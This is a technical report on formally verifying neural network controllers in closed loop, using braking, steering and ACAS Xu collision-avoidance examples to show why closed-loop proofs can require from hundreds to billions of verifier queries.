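# Why verifying neural network controllers in closed loop needs very fast verifiers

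## Neural network controllers, feedback loops and verifiers

A neural network controller is a neural network whose output controls a physical machine, such as by setting an aircraft's turn rate, the torque at a robot's joint, or a car's braking force. Neural network verification tries to prove that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in some range, including the infinitely many inputs that nobody has tested. Engineers verify a controller when they want a guarantee, and not only a good test record, that the machine will stay out of danger.

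Control engineers call the machine the plant. Its state, x, is a list of numbers that sums up its condition at one moment, for instance position, speed and heading. The controller, π, is a function from the state to a command, such as a steering angle. A second function, f, which engineers derive from physics or fit to measurements, gives the next state from the present state and the command. Put together, they make one equation:

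x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

Each application of this equation is one control step, in which the network runs once and the plant then moves for a fixed time under the resulting command. The plant and controller form a closed loop because the command at one step helps determine the state, and so the network's input, at the next. Everett's tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) adds bounded terms for sensor noise and for disturbances to the plant. Everett also points out the main difficulty of analysing such loops, which is that any looseness in the estimate of the network's output carries into the next input and compounds from step to step.

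### Why engineers use networks as controllers

Some networks replace a precomputed table of decisions that is too large for the memory of the machine that would use it. Others imitate a slow optimiser. In model predictive control, for example, a computer plans the next stretch of motion by solving a new optimisation problem at every control step. A network that reproduces the solutions needs only a few matrix multiplications. James Ferlez and Yasser Shoukry published AReN, a method for choosing the architecture of such a network.

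A third group of controllers learns by trial and reward (reinforcement learning) or from demonstrations (imitation learning), but neither a reward function nor a set of demonstrations guarantees anything about the controller's behaviour. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), reports that learned robot controllers are now typically deep networks. It lists three reasons they are hard to trust: people cannot easily interpret them, they generalise poorly to situations unlike their training, and small adversarial changes to the input can cause errors.

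Most of the networks in this report are ReLU networks, named after the rectified linear unit, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each layer turns a list of numbers z into a new list max(Wz + b, 0), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of constants, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. Each entry of the new list is the output of one neuron. The last layer leaves out the maximum.

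### What a verifier query asks

A verifier is a program that takes a network π, a set X of inputs and a set Y of permitted outputs, and tries to decide whether

for all x in X, π(x) lies in Y.

This is one query. In the simplest case X and Y are boxes, where each input and output has its own lower and upper limit. The plant function f does not appear, so the query concerns an open-loop property, which covers a single evaluation of the network and not what the machine does afterwards. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three possible answers: the property holds, it is violated, or the verifier cannot tell. When the property is violated, many verifiers also return a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y.

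In practice, a query also has a time limit. Each instance in the field's annual competition consists of a network, a property and a timeout (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A benchmark might contain a hundred instances, each with a timeout of 3.6 minutes.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Liu and colleagues cover only sound methods, but many of these give up completeness for speed. They do so by computing an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce from X but may also contain others. If the over-approximation fits inside Y, the property holds. If part of it lies outside Y, the result is inconclusive, because that part may contain no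 output the network can produce. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) likewise explains that such methods can prove a property, but that a failed proof doesn't settle whether the property holds.

### Pushing a box through three neurons

The cheapest over-approximation comes from interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges in place of single numbers. Suppose a small vehicle keeps to the middle of a wide lane. Its controller has two inputs, the speed s in metres per second and the sideways offset d from the middle in metres, and one output, a steering angle u in degrees. Two hidden neurons feed one output neuron:

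- h₁ = max(0, s + d)
- h₂ = max(0, s − d)
- u = h₁ − h₂

The query is whether the steering angle stays between −6.5 and 6.5 degrees for every speed from 2 to 4 and every offset from −3 to 3.

The sum s + d is at least 2 − 3 = −1 and at most 4 + 3 = 7. The ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h₁ lies between 0 and 7. The difference s − d has the same range as the sum, so h₂ also lies between 0 and 7. These bounds allow u to be anywhere from 0 − 7 = −7 to 7 − 0 = 7. That range exceeds the limits, so the answer is "unknown".

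Yet the property is true. When the speed is at least the size of the offset, both sums are non-negative, s cancels out, and u equals 2d, which stays between −6 and 6. At lower speeds one of the neurons outputs zero and the angle is smaller still. The extra degree comes from a combination that cannot occur. For u to reach 7, s + d would have to be 7 and h₂ would have to be 0, but s + d is 7 only at s = 4 and d = 3, where h₂ is 1. Interval arithmetic allows this combination because it ignores that both neurons depend on the same s and d.

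The usual remedy is to cut the input box into smaller boxes and repeat the calculation on each. Cutting along the speed axis gives the following:

| Speed | h₁ and h₂ (each) | Steering angle u | Within ±6.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0 to 7 | −7 to 7 | unknown |
| 2 to 3 | 0 to 6 | −6 to 6 | proved |
| 3 to 4 | 0 to 7 | −7 to 7 | unknown |
| 3 to 3.5 | 0 to 6.5 | −6.5 to 6.5 | proved |
| 3.5 to 4 | 0.5 to 7 | −6.5 to 6.5 | proved |

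Answering the query takes five passes through the network, and three of the boxes together cover the original one. The number of passes needed rises quickly as the limit approaches the true maximum. Proving a limit of 6.01 degrees would require cutting the speeds between 3 and 4 into at least a hundred pieces. A limit of exactly 6 is also true, but no finite number of cuts can prove it this way. The number of boxes also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Everett notes that halving the range of each of n inputs makes 2ⁿ boxes. Linear bound propagation carries formulas in the inputs through the network instead of just ranges. Each pass loses less precision but takes more computation.

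A complete verifier cannot answer "unknown". If asked about a limit of 5 degrees, it would have to return a counterexample such as s = 4, d = 3, where the angle is 6. One way to do this is to split each neuron into two cases, one where its sum is positive and one where it outputs zero. Within each combination of cases, the whole network is a linear formula plus a constant. A network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids very long running times in the worst case. Their verifier, also named Reluplex, delays splitting neurons for as long as it can, and often had to split only about a tenth of them.

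### ACAS Xu, the standard example

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks, which have been the field's best-known example ever since and are still among the competition's benchmarks. ACAS Xu is the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, ACAS Xu advises the unmanned aircraft whether to turn. Its designers modelled an encounter as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty and computed a score for every possible advisory in millions of situations, which produced an enormous table.

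Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, set out to shrink it. Even after thinning by a factor of 180, the table for horizontal turns took up more than 2 gigabytes, while older certified aircraft computers could be expected to hold less than 120 megabytes. The table has seven inputs:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading
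- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The five possible advisories are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right turns at 3 degrees per second.

A single network of about 600,000 parameters reduced the storage to 2.4 megabytes, but evaluating it took 50 times as long as looking up the table. This was too slow because the system has one second between advisories and may need hundreds of evaluations in that time, with up to 30 intruders and uncertain sensor readings. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories. Only one network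 runs in any given situation, and it takes the remaining five inputs. This was slightly faster than using the table. In the version that Katz and colleagues verified, each network has six hidden layers and a total of 300 ReLU neurons.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) models ACAS Xu as a closed loop with a control step of one second. At each step, the previous advisory and the time to loss of vertical separation determine which network is used. That network's advisory sets the turn rate, both aircraft fly for one second, and the cycle repeats from their new positions. Each advisory therefore affects later ones through both the motion of the aircraft and the choice of the next network. The unsafe states are those in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation left.

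These networks are a research benchmark, and the operational system still relies on tables. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, report that there are five tables of 944 megabytes each. They compared five of the 45 networks with the tables and found agreement on 92 to 99 percent of the states in which the table advises no turn, but on only 57 to 70 percent of those in which it advises one. Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94 percent for turning advisories, but they tested the single large network and used tables of a different size, so the numbers are not directly comparable. With either set of figures, a proof about the networks is only weak evidence about the operational system. The networks are still a good test of verification methods because they are public and the danger is easy to state.

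### The claim of 2021

Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry (2021), in *Fast BATLLNN*, presented a verifier that accepts only one special network architecture and only box-shaped limits on the output, and gains a great deal of speed in return. To justify the trade they made an argument about closed loops. Ferlez and Shoukry, in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, give a shorter version of it. Spelled out, it has three premises:

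1. **Closed loop.** Safety is a property of plant and controller together over time, so checking the network's inputs and outputs once is not enough.
2. **Many queries.** A proof about the closed loop calls the verifier many times.
3. **Query time.** The time per query therefore decides which closed-loop proofs are feasible.

Simple arithmetic supports the third premise. On one processor, a million queries take about 11.5 days at one second each and about 17 minutes at one millisecond each. A billion queries take about 11.5 days even at one millisecond each.

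Ferlez and colleagues offer little direct evidence for the second and third premises. They cite two earlier works as examples of repeated verifier calls, and their own experiments time individual queries without verifying any closed loop. The number of queries a real proof needs has to be measured, and it depends partly on the verifier. In the steering example, each interval pass took almost no time, but the loose answers made more passes necessary. A verifier that is fast because it is loose can therefore need so many more queries that it saves no time overall.

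## Why one check of the network does not show that the system is safe

The first premise of Ferlez and colleagues is that safety is a property of the closed loop, and a car with a simple braking rule is enough to test it.

### One braking rule, two cars

The car drives at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Its network takes the gap and the speed as inputs and outputs a braking command. Suppose a verifier has proved that the network commands full braking whenever the gap is under 40 metres, whatever the speed.

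A car that decelerates at b metres per second squared needs v²/(2b) metres to stop from a speed of v. If v is 20 metres per second and b is 8, the car stops in 25 metres, with 15 metres to spare. On a wet road b might be only 4. The car then needs 50 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. The network is the same in both cases, and the proved property still holds. The outcome changes because the plant function f is different, and the query did not include f.

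Safety also depends on how often the network runs. The figures above assume that it runs continuously. If it runs once a second, it may receive a gap of 41 metres, leave the brakes off without breaking the rule, and run again when the gap is 21 metres. Even the car with good brakes then crashes. That car has 15 metres to spare, so it is safe only if the network runs at least once every 0.75 seconds.

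Here a faster loop is safer, as control engineers usually expect. But a faster loop can also be harder to prove safe. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) discusses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Running the same controller more often shrinks the region that existing methods can prove safe, because every extra step adds over-approximation error.

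### The ten properties checked on ACAS Xu

The best-known open-loop properties of a controller are the ten that Katz and colleagues checked on the ACAS Xu networks in 2017. "No answer" in the table means Reluplex timed out.

| | Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Clear of conflict scores below a fixed threshold (low is good) | Held on 41 networks, no answer on 4 |
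| 2 | Intruder distant and much slower | Clear of conflict is never the worst-scored advisory | Held on 1, violated on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder close, straight ahead, approaching | Some turn | Held on 42 |
| 4 | Intruder close, straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Some turn | Held on 42 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Held on 1 |
| 6 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | Held on 1 |
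| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | No answer on 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | Violated on 1 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | Held on 1 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | Held on 1 |

Only properties 3, 4, 5 and 9 require a turn. The other six mostly guard against needless or inconsistent advisories. A violation doesn't always mean danger, either. Katz and colleagues treat the 35 violations of property 2 as acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory and may keep advising a turn when the intruder is already far away. The violation of property 8, however, was a real defect. The network's output differed from the lookup table, simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the network was to be retrained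 to fix it.

Katz and colleagues left the question of whether the advisories prevent collisions for future work. Two years later, their co-authors Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, called the properties "only sanity checks", which ought to hold but don't guarantee safety over time. Bak and Tran then found near-collisions in the closed loop, which supports this judgement.

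Property 3, the head-on case, is a good one to examine closely, because it held on every network tested and the situation is plainly dangerous. It applies when all of the following are true:

- the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away
- it lies within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- the two headings are almost exactly opposite
- the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more

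Safety also depends on three things this property does not cover: how the aircraft responds to the turn, which advisories come next, and what the network does in all other states.

### How the aircraft responds

At these speeds the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. Starting 1,800 feet apart, they are within 500 feet after about two-thirds of a second. In that time even a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by only about 12 feet. If the two are at the same altitude, a near-collision follows whichever advisory the network gives. Only an earlier turn, at a distance that property 3 does not cover, could have prevented it. The query contains neither the turn rate nor the 500-foot limit, so checking it does not reveal this problem.

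Julian and Kochenderfer measured how much the plant matters for a fixed set of networks. Their test system, VerticalCAS, advises a pilot to climb or descend and is loosely modelled on an early version of ACAS X for large aircraft. They computed an over-approximation of all the states that an encounter with a level-flying intruder could reach, then repeated the calculation with increasingly loose assumptions about the pilot. For instance, they assumed that a first advisory to climb would lead the pilot to accelerate upward at 12.2 feet per second squared, plus or minus a slack δ.

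| Slack δ (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical separation when horizontal separation is lost (ft) | Proved safe? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | yes |
| 2 | 215 | yes |
| 4 | 113 | yes |
| 5 | 101 | yes |
| 6 | 12 | no |

A near-collision in this system means less than 100 feet of vertical separation, so the proof at δ = 5 succeeds by one foot. The failure at δ = 6 is weaker evidence because it may come from over-approximation, and Julian and Kochenderfer do not conclude that the real system is unsafe there. Still, the networks were the same in every row, so any open-loop property that held in the first row also held in the last.

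### Which advisories come next

Property 3 requires a turn but does not specify its direction. Even if the property applied at every distance, a network could satisfy it at each step by alternating between strong left and strong right every second, and the aircraft would fly almost straight on. A single encounter can also pass through several of the 45 networks, and proving a property for each network separately does not cover the sequence.

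Julian and Kochenderfer found this kind of failure in VerticalCAS when they let the pilot respond up to three seconds late. Even when they allowed no variation in the accelerations, many near-collisions became reachable. Suppose the intruder is slightly above the aircraft. The network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb, and the aircraft rises past the intruder's altitude. The network may then reverse and advise a climb, just as the pilot begins to descend. They fixed the problem without changing the networks, by adding a rule that repeats the previous advisory whenever a second reversal is due. Their analysis showed that, with this rule, the system avoids near-collisions despite the delay.

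Switching a pilot's instructions from climb to descend, or the reverse, is sometimes the only way to avoid a collision, so an engineer cannot simply forbid all reversals. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, give an example of a dangerous one. A network for vertical collision avoidance has told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then switches to a descent at the same rate, and six seconds later the aircraft have a near mid-air collision. To tell a good reversal from a bad one, an engineer has to know where both aircraft will be some seconds later.

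### The states outside the property

The ACAS Xu networks are designed for distances up to 60,760 feet, at any bearing and relative heading, with the aircraft flying at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at 0 to 1,200. Property 3 covers about one forty-millionth of that five-dimensional volume. Volume is a poor measure of danger, and most of the remaining states are harmless, but some dangerous states also lie outside the region that property 3 covers. For example, a network that satisfies property 3 could still give any advice when the intruder is 1,900 feet away.

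The braking rule has the same flaw. It allows the network to accelerate to 30 metres per second while the gap is still above 40 metres, and from that speed even the car with good brakes needs 56 metres to stop.

Checking larger input regions would leave fewer inputs unchecked, but the verifier may not be able to finish. Reluplex gave no answer at all for only one of its ten properties, property 7, which covered the full input range of one network. Even a check of every input would not show that the system is safe unless the required output was the right one for the plant.

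### When an open-loop property is enough

The best objection to this section's premise is that one check of the network can be enough. An engineer can first work out what a controller must do to keep the plant safe, then use a verifier to check whether the network does it. This check is open-loop, but if the network passes, the closed-loop system is safe.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, give the exact condition. Let ψ be a property of a controller's inputs and outputs. Then ψ is enough if both of these hold:

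1. The network π satisfies ψ.
2. For every controller g that satisfies ψ, the plant controlled by g is safe.

A neural network verifier can check the first statement. The second is a theorem about the plant, and no particular network appears in it.

Their main example is a car that tries to stay on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step the wind speed w changes by at most 1, and the car's sideways position p changes by its sideways velocity plus the wind speed. A sensor reports the position with an error e of at most 0.25. The network receives the present reading s and the previous reading s⁻, and its output u is added to the velocity. The property ψ requires that whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

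|u + 2s − s⁻| < 1.25.

This looks arbitrary until one puts it into the plant's equations. Call the quantity between the bars r. Then the old position and velocity cancel out, and what remains is

next position = (change in wind) − 2e + e⁻ + r,

where e⁻ is the previous sensor error. The right-hand side is smaller in size than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3. The next reading is therefore within 3.25, so ψ applies again at the next step, and so on forever. A car that starts at rest in the middle, in still air, never strays 3 units from the centre of the road.

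A single open-loop property can prove a closed loop safe when a separate proof about the plant shows that any controller with that property is safe. Properties that engineers choose because they sound sensible, like the braking rule and the ten ACAS Xu properties, do not prove the closed loop safe. Teuber and colleagues, whose VerSAILLE method derives properties backed by a proof about the plant, prove a general version of this result. It needs an invariant, a set of states that the plant never leaves as long as every command is permitted. If the network gives only permitted commands in every state of the invariant, the closed loop is safe for all time.

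The numbers in the property still depend on the plant. If the wind can change by 2 per step, the bound on the crosswind car's position becomes 4, the sensor may report values that ψ doesn't cover, and the guarantee is lost even though the network still satisfies ψ. A correct braking rule would likewise include the deceleration b and the time T between evaluations. It would require the car never to speed up, and to brake fully whenever the gap is at most v²/(2b) + vT. At 20 metres per second with T = 0.1 seconds, the threshold is 27 metres for the car with good brakes but 52 metres on the wet road, where the original 40 metres would be too short.

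A derived property is also reliable only if the model it was derived from is accurate. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved a set of control rules safe for a car on a single highway lane, assuming a minimum braking force and a maximum reaction time. They then checked two networks against conditions derived from those rules and found many counterexamples. They attribute these to a mismatch between the simulator used to train the networks and the written specification of the cars.

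Such a property can also be too strict. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) derives one for an earlier set of VerticalCAS networks. It calls an advisory "safeable" if, after the pilot has followed it for one second, the strongest available reversal or strengthening can still prevent a collision. A system that always gives a safeable advisory when one exists will avoid every intruder that starts in the safeable region. The networks failed this test 3,957 times. About two-thirds of the failures were clear-of-conflict advisories, and some of these were plainly wrong because a collision was imminent. Many other failures lay on the border between climbing and descending, where the property requires the network to switch at one exact point. No trained network can be expected to do that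 everywhere, so a failure there is weak evidence of danger.

Checking this one property of nine small networks also took 42,032 queries. The borders of the unsafe regions are curved, like the graph of the stopping distance v²/(2b), and Reluplex accepts only straight-edged regions. Julian and colleagues divided the aircraft's climb rate into 100 ranges, replaced the curves with straight segments and cut the regions into thin slices, each of which became a separate query.

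## Where the many verifier queries come from

Ferlez and colleagues' second premise is that a proof about a closed loop calls the verifier many times. In published proofs, the number of calls ranges from fewer than two hundred to almost fifteen billion. It depends on how finely the engineer has to divide the state space and on which of two standard procedures, propagation or tabulation, they use. Propagation follows a set of states forward, one control step at a time. Tabulation divides the whole state space into small boxes, or cells, finds which commands the network can give in each cell, and then works out how the machine moves from cell to cell.

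### Propagation

Propagation begins with all the states in which the machine might start, usually a box. A program then repeats three operations at every control step:

1. Bound the commands that the network can output anywhere in the current set of states.
2. Put the states and commands through the plant function, and enclose everything that comes out in a new set of some simple shape, such as a box.
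3. Check that the new set contains no unsafe state, and make it the current set.

If no set contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe up to the horizon. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) follows this pattern for continuous-time plants. NNV, one of the two works Ferlez and colleagues cite as examples of repeated verifier calls, is also a propagation tool.

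Computing each lower or upper limit of a box takes a separate verifier call. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) therefore call their verifier 2n times per step for a system with n state variables, or 2nT times over T steps. Each call covers one step of the network and the plant together. They tested the method on twelve problems from the 2025 round of a competition for closed-loop verification tools, with 2 to 12 state variables and horizons of 10 to 50 steps. The formula gives between 80 and 1,200 calls for these problems. For an adaptive cruise control system with 6 variables and 50 steps, it gives 600 calls, and the whole proof took half a second.

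These numbers are small enough for a slow verifier, since one that took a second per call would finish 1,200 calls in 20 minutes. The second premise matters mainly when propagation in this plain form fails, which happens often because the computed sets grow until they touch unsafe states that the machine cannot reach. The usual remedy, as in the steering example, is to cut the sets into cells.

### Why the cells must be small

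A plant with a single state variable is enough to show the problem. Let the next state be

x⁺ = x + u,

and let a network with two neurons compute the command

u = max(0, −0.5x) − max(0, 0.5x).

At most one of the neurons is active for any x, and u always equals −0.5x. Each control step therefore halves the state, so if x starts between −1 and 1, the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

Propagation gives a much worse result. For x from −1 to 1, the command lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and these bounds are exact. But adding the range of u to the range of x gives −1.5 to 1.5, so the computed set grows although every state shrinks. For x⁺ to reach 1.5, the network would have to output 0.5 at x = 1, and it outputs 0.5 only at x = −1. The steering example had the same kind of error between two neurons, but here it arises between the network and the plant, so a more precise verifier doesn't help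 as long as it returns only a range for u.

Smaller cells do help. For x between 0 and 1, u lies between −0.5 and 0, and the sum lies between −0.5 and 1. The cell from −1 to 0 gives the mirror image. Two cells thus prove that the state stays between −1 and 1, and since the next set lies inside the starting set, it stays there forever. With N equal cells, the bound on the next state is ±(0.5 + 1/N):

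| Cells | Bound on the next state |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±1 |
| 4 | ±0.75 |
| 20 | ±0.55 |
| 100 | ±0.51 |

The excess over the true value of 0.5 is half the width of a cell. Halving the excess takes twice as many cells, which is manageable with one state variable. With d variables, 20 cells along each axis make 20ᵈ cells, which is 400 for two variables, 8,000 for three and 64 million for six. Verifying 64 million cells takes two years at one second per cell and 18 hours at one millisecond per cell, so in this case the speed of the verifier decides whether the proof is practical.

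At slightly higher dimensions, even a very fast verifier is too slow to check every cell in a grid. The competition's quadrotor and airplane problems have 12 state variables, so a grid with 20 cells per axis would have about 4 million billion cells. Checking them all would take 130 years at one microsecond per cell.

A uniform grid is the worst case. When the variables do not affect each other, an engineer can treat each axis separately and needs only 20 cells per axis. More often, a program starts with large cells and splits only those on which the proof fails. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) does this for a certificate, splitting each failed cell into 2ⁿ smaller ones, where n is the number of state dimensions. The saving depends on how much of the state space is difficult. If every cell failed, four rounds of splitting in six dimensions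 would produce 17 million cells.

### How errors accumulate

The example so far covers a single control step, but the error compounds over several. Without any cutting, at each step the computed bound grows by 50% while the true bound halves, so the ratio between them triples. After ten steps the computed bound is about ±58 and the true one is ±0.001.

Cutting the starting set delays this growth but does not stop it, because the width of each piece still grows by half at every step. Keeping the bound within ±1 takes 58 starting pieces for ten steps and 3,326 for twenty. Cutting the current set again at each step takes only two pieces per step, however long the horizon. Akinwande and colleagues measured the same effect on two of their benchmark problems. With 96 pieces allowed, cutting later sets too made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than cutting only the starting set.

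The shape of the sets adds further error. Suppose a plant with two state variables simply rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step. The smallest axis-aligned box that contains a square rotated by 45 degrees is about 1.4 times as wide as the square. The next step rotates that whole box, including its empty corners. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide as the original square. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) uses the term *wrapping effect* for the way such errors compound in a closed loop, and likewise recommends splitting the sets.

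Akinwande and colleagues' tool encloses states in boxes, while a rival tool, CORA, uses zonotopes, more flexible shapes with slanted sides. On a unicycle problem and two navigation problems, where the motion rotates the set of states, the box-based tool took 3 to 14 times as long as CORA. Akinwande and colleagues think the wrapping error is the likely reason, since their tool has to do more splitting to make up for it.

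Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, compared several remedies on a point mass with a position and a velocity, controlled by a network of ten hidden neurons over five steps. They measured error by comparing the area of the computed set with that of the smallest box around simulated states, where an error of 1 means the computed set has twice the box's area.

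| Method | Error | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Network and plant bounded separately | 654,556 | 0.023 |
| Network and plant bounded together | 1,590 | 0.017 |
| The same, with the starting set cut into 16 cells | 34 | 0.263 |

The first improvement comes from replacing the range of u with a formula in x, which takes no extra time. In the one-variable example, linear bound propagation can show that u is at most 0.25 − 0.5x. Then x + u is at most 0.25 + 0.5x, which never exceeds 0.75, half the bound from separate ranges. The remaining improvement takes 16 times as many runs and about 16 times as long. Even the best of the three results is loose by this measure, since its set has 35 times the area of the box around the simulated states.

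An exact calculation avoids the over-approximation, but the number of sets can still multiply. Kochdumper and colleagues explain that the exact set of outputs of a ReLU network with v neurons can consist of up to 2ᵛ convex pieces. Each piece then has to go through the plant and back into the network, where it may split again. Tools that worked this way eventually had to merge pieces to limit their number, which brought the over-approximation back.

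*OVERT* (2021), which introduces a tool for plants with nonlinear dynamics, points out that accumulated error can make the reachable sets large over long horizons, even when the starting set is small. It also notes that the pieces of a split starting set are independent, so separate processors can work on them at the same time. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of queries.

Splitting the starting set is still normal practice. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) divides it into a uniform grid and handles each cell separately. The method first simulates a dense sample of starting states from each cell. If any run fails, the cell contains a real counterexample, so there is no need to run the verifier on it.

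### Tabulation

Tabulation makes the division into cells the first step of the proof. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, describe it for networks that choose from a short list of actions, such as the advisories of ACAS Xu:

1. Divide the state space into cells.
2. For every cell and every action, ask the verifier whether the network chooses that action anywhere in the cell. Make a list for each cell of the actions that the verifier cannot rule out.
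3. For every cell and every action on its list, use the plant function to compute a region that contains all possible next states. Record each cell that this region overlaps.
4. Mark the cells in which the machine may start. At each control step, replace the marked cells with the cells recorded for them.

If no unsafe cell is ever marked, the machine is safe over the steps calculated. If the set of marked cells also stops changing, the machine is safe for all time, because every later step would mark the same cells. The set isn't guaranteed to stop changing, but it did in all of Julian and Kochenderfer's collision avoidance experiments.

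All the verifier queries are made in step 2. Their number is the number of cells times the number of actions, multiplied by the number of networks if there are several. This number doesn't depend on the horizon or the plant, so one table of actions can be reused under many different assumptions about how the machine responds. When Julian and Kochenderfer varied the pilot's acceleration in VerticalCAS, only steps 3 and 4 had to change. However, the verifier has to check every cell in the grid, including those the machine never enters.

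Tabulation also over-approximates. It treats every action on a cell's list as possible from any point in the cell, and step 3 rounds every region up to whole cells. Larger cells make both errors worse.

### A million queries for a toy car

Julian and Kochenderfer first tried the method on the mountain car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. The car starts in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to gather speed. The state is the car's position, between −1.2 and 0.6, and its velocity, between −0.07 and 0.07. At each step, a network with five hidden layers of 30 neurons selects whether to push left, push right or coast. Julian and Kochenderfer wanted to prove that the car reaches the top of the hill, at position 0.6, from every starting state.

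The main obstacle was cells that overlapped their own next region. The calculation cannot rule out that a car in such a cell stays there forever, so Julian and Kochenderfer kept dividing these cells until none were left. The problem is worst at low speed. The track is 1.8 units long, but a car that moves 0.001 units per step leaves its cell within one step only if the cell is narrower than 0.001 units or the car's velocity changes enough. The grid also had to be fine at the bottom of the valley and on a stretch of the slope where the engine barely overcomes gravity.

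The final grid had 341,523 cells with three actions each, which makes slightly over a million queries. Julian and Kochenderfer filled in the table with two verifiers, Reluplex and the newer ReluVal, which computes bounds with formulas and splits the input box when the bounds are too loose. They also tried using 100 random samples per cell instead of a verifier.

| Method | Time on one processor (s) | Actions listed, all cells together |
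|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 173 | 344,126 |
| ReluVal | 73 | 344,127 |
| Reluplex | 57,360 | 344,130 |

Reluplex took almost 16 hours, or about 56 milliseconds per query. ReluVal took about 71 microseconds per query, nearly 800 times less. It also finished before the sampling, which required 34 million evaluations of the network.

The small differences in the last column matter. Random sampling missed one action in one cell, so any conclusion from its table would ignore every path that begins with that action and would not be a proof. Reluplex made the opposite mistake and listed three extra actions, which the network chooses only just outside the cells in question. Extra actions can prevent a valid proof but can't make a false claim appear proven. A stricter numerical tolerance removed them.

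Most of the queries concerned cells with only one action. Every cell has at least one action, and the 341,523 cells have 344,127 actions in total, so more than 99 percent of the cells have exactly one. Only the few cells on the border between two actions are ambiguous.

Once the table was complete, following the cells forward took a couple of seconds and proved that the car always reaches the top. Julian and Kochenderfer then added a random disturbance to the engine's push. The proof succeeded up to a disturbance of 0.25, where the full push counts as 1. In simulations in which the disturbance always opposed the engine, the car still reached the top for any value below 0.5. Simulations cannot establish the true limit, but the comparison suggests that over-approximation roughly halved the disturbance the proof could tolerate, even with 341,523 cells for two state variables.

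### Fifteen billion queries for two aircraft

The same paper contains an early analysis of VerticalCAS, the system that tells a pilot to climb or descend, in which Reluplex answered 32.8 million queries in 175 CPU-hours (one CPU-hour is one processor working for an hour). In their later study, Julian and Kochenderfer repeated the analysis with ReluVal and new networks. They divided the relative altitude into 380 ranges, the aircraft's climb rate into 43, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation into 40, giving 653,600 cells. The altitude ranges were narrowest near zero, where the danger is greatest. Each cell needed a query for each of nine advisories and nine networks, and ReluVal answered the total of 52.5 million queries in 5.54 CPU-hours.

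The later study also introduced HorizontalCAS, which advises turns and loosely follows an early version of ACAS Xu. Its state is the intruder's position in two dimensions, its relative heading, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It uses 40 networks with five advisories each. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the heading into 360 one-degree segments and used small position cells near the aircraft and in the areas leading to it. This produced 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion queries, which ReluVal answered in 227 CPU-hours.

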